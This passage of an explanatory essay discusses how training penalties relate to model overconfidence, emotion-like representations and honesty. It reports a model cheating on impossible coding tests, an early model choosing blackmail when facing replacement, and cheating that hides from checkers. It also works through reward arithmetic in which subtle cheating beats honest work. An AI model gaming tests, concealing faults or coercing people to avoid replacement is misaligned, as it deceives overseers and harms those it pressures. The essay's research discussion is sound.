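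Stating the scheme wasn't enough. When it was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, worse than if they had always abstained, because they were too confident. If a model answers with 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, a penalty of 3 gives it an average score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 per answer. An instruction can't correct this, because the model applies the threshold to its own mistaken confidence. Training can correct it, because the rewards depend on how often the answers are actually right.

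### Whether the model has to expect the penalty

The threat of dismissal deters workers only if they expect it. Anyone who accepts step four of the argument assumes that a penalty must work the same way in a model.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the model's weights only after the answer is finished, and the score normally never appears in the text the model reads. This is why Kalai and colleagues call penalties for wrong answers "invisible to the model". After a penalty, the model is somewhat more likely to write "I don't know" on its next attempt, but the text it reads contains no record of the lost point.

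Training is more like breeding than threatening. A breeder who keeps only the gentlest dogs of each generation will get gentler dogs without having to frighten any of them. In the same way, a training program can make a model cautious by repeatedly adjusting its weights, even if the model does not expect to be penalised.

A trained model may still expect a penalty. A model that works out how its answer will be marked can often earn a higher reward, so training may strengthen the computations that help it do that. Models that write software also run tests and read the results, so they observe some of their failures while they can still respond. Language models have also learned from text written by people who were afraid of getting things wrong.

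### What models learn from human fear

Representing a character's fear helps a language model predict what the character will do next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its internal activity on each story. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left a pattern characteristic of that emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

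The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the size of the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew more active and the "calm" vector grew less active.

The researchers also added vectors to the model's internal activations as it ran, a technique called steering. They had the model choose between two activities at a time and rated each activity by the results, as chess federations rate players. Steering with the "blissful" vector as the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The vectors therefore affect what the model chooses.

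Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a task in which the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector was weak at first, grew stronger after each failed attempt, and peaked as the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. It subsided once the shortcut passed. Across a set of similar tasks, the model cheated more when steered towards "desperate" and less when steered towards "calm".

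In a different test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair. An unreleased early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Desperation made blackmail more likely, while calm made it less likely.

If desperation about failing tests is the closest thing a model has to fear of error, these results are a reason not to add more of it. Deming similarly complained that frightened workers adjust the figures to meet their quotas. But weakening the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant. A little nervousness may be useful, although this was one vector in one unreleased version, and nervousness about doing harm is different from fear of getting an answer wrong.

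Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings don't imply that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting pattern of activity that amounted to the assistant's own emotional state, and so nothing like a nurse's dread of giving the wrong dose, which can last for years. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters to the current passage, which might belong to a character in a story, although the model can look back at earlier passages. A pattern that comes and goes with the text probably wouldn't count as an aversive state under theories that tie such states to a persistent urge to escape them.

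According to Anthropic, the emotion vectors come largely from pretraining, and later training changes when they become active. In this model, later training made the "broody" and "gloomy" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" vectors less active. A model whose later training included no penalties would still have been pretrained on text about fear.

### Distress after repeated failure

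Google's models have produced the most striking examples of text that sounds like fear of error. BGR's *Gemini Has A Major Confidence Problem* describes a user who left Gemini building a compiler and came back to find that it had called itself "an absolute fool" and "a disgrace to my profession".

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) studies such responses more systematically by having users repeatedly reject a model's answers. According to the researchers' summary, 35% of responses from a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, showed high frustration. The rate was below 1% in every model they tested from outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

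The difference seems to arise after pretraining. *Gemma Needs Therapy*, a conference version of the study, reports similar tendencies in the pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Later training amplified them in Gemma but reduced them in the other two. Models can evidently be trained to avoid errors without becoming distressed, at least in what they write.

The researchers nearly eliminated the behaviour with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Training on only 280 pairs, all on mathematics, reduced the rate in Gemma from 35% to 0.3%. Training against some outputs made the model sound less afraid, which is some evidence against the idea that penalties and fear must come together.

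In a later post, *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, researchers tried several ways of provoking the same frustration in Gemma 4 but failed, and they didn't know what had changed. The post also cites bursts of frustration reported in the system card for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, so the behaviour isn't confined to Google's models.

*Gemma Needs Help* leaves open whether there is any experience behind the text, but says that reducing distress could become morally imperative if the output reflects genuine internal states. Reducing distress also matters in practice, because a model that despairs may abandon its task. If a model produces less distressed writing, whatever produced that writing may be gone, or the model may only have stopped expressing it.

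Anthropic suggests teaching a model not to associate failing tests with desperation, or choosing pretraining text that shows people staying resilient under pressure. Developers can also influence a model's behaviour without relying on fear by describing the character they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model's values and behaviour, and says that it plays a crucial role in training.

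### Hiding a mistake and admitting one

A penalty applies only to faults that someone detects. In Edmondson's hospital study, the number of recorded errors seemed to depend on how willing staff were to report them. Something similar can happen in training even if the model has no wish to protect itself.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.5 on average. Cheating earns 1 if the checker misses it and −1 if the checker catches it. The checker catches 90% of clumsy cheats and 10% of subtle ones.

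- Clumsy cheating earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average.
- Subtle cheating earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average.

Training will tend to eliminate clumsy cheating and favour subtle cheating over honest work. A penalty of more than 4 would make honesty the better choice, because at exactly 4 cheating earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, the same as honest work. But if the model found a way to cheat that the checker caught only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to be more than 49. Better detection helps more reliably than a harsher penalty, as it does with employees.

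Researchers have found that penalising the visible signs of misconduct can remove the signs while the misconduct continues. Anthropic warns of a similar risk in training a model not to express emotions. The underlying patterns may remain, and the model may learn to conceal other things too. This would be hard to notice. In Anthropic's coding experiments, steering a model towards desperation sometimes increased cheating while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

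OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make it worthwhile for a model to admit a fault. OpenAI calls it an early proof of concept. After answering, the model produces a second output, the confession, that reports whether it broke its instructions or took a shortcut it shouldn't have. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the model spent most of its training on ordinary tasks, but a quarter of the time it did a task and then reported on its own compliance.

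The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. Willison (2026) quotes Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, who compare the scheme to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. The model keeps any reward it earned by misbehaving, even after it confesses.

Taking away the reward a model earned by cheating when it confesses would encourage lying. Suppose a model has cheated at a task and earned 1. An honest confession earns another 1, while a false denial earns another 1 only if the judge believes it. If the judge catches a quarter of false denials, the model averages 1.75 in total by lying and gets 2 by confessing. If confessing meant losing the 1 it earned by cheating, it would get only 1 in total, and lying would earn more.

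| | Confess | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps its task reward | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 |
| Confessing forfeits the task reward | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 |

If a model keeps its task reward when it confesses, confessing is better for it than lying as long as the judge catches some false denials. The same was true for workers who faced no penalty for the errors they reported. The scheme would go wrong if it rewarded admissions instead of honesty, because the model could then earn more by misbehaving and confessing, like Schubert's robot that got hurt in order to enjoy the treatment. A model that has done nothing wrong must therefore be able to earn just as much by saying so.

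OpenAI's researchers tested whether the trained model invented facts, ignored instructions, pursued hidden agendas or exploited flaws in how a task was scored. They reported that its self-reports became more honest in all four areas. The model often confessed to faults that its main answer had concealed. This is promising because a developer who learns of a fault can correct whatever encouraged it. It is less clear how well the results would hold up under heavier training. Barak and his colleagues argue that a model is less likely to find ways to cheat the honesty reward than the ordinary reward, but their claim that this training will produce maximally honest confessions is a hypothesis.

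Confession training still uses a negative signal, since a false denial scores lower than the truth, but it penalises the lie rather than the original fault. It can't expose mistakes that the model doesn't recognise, such as a wrong birthday given confidently. To reduce such errors, a developer still has to make a wrong answer score lower than "I don't know".
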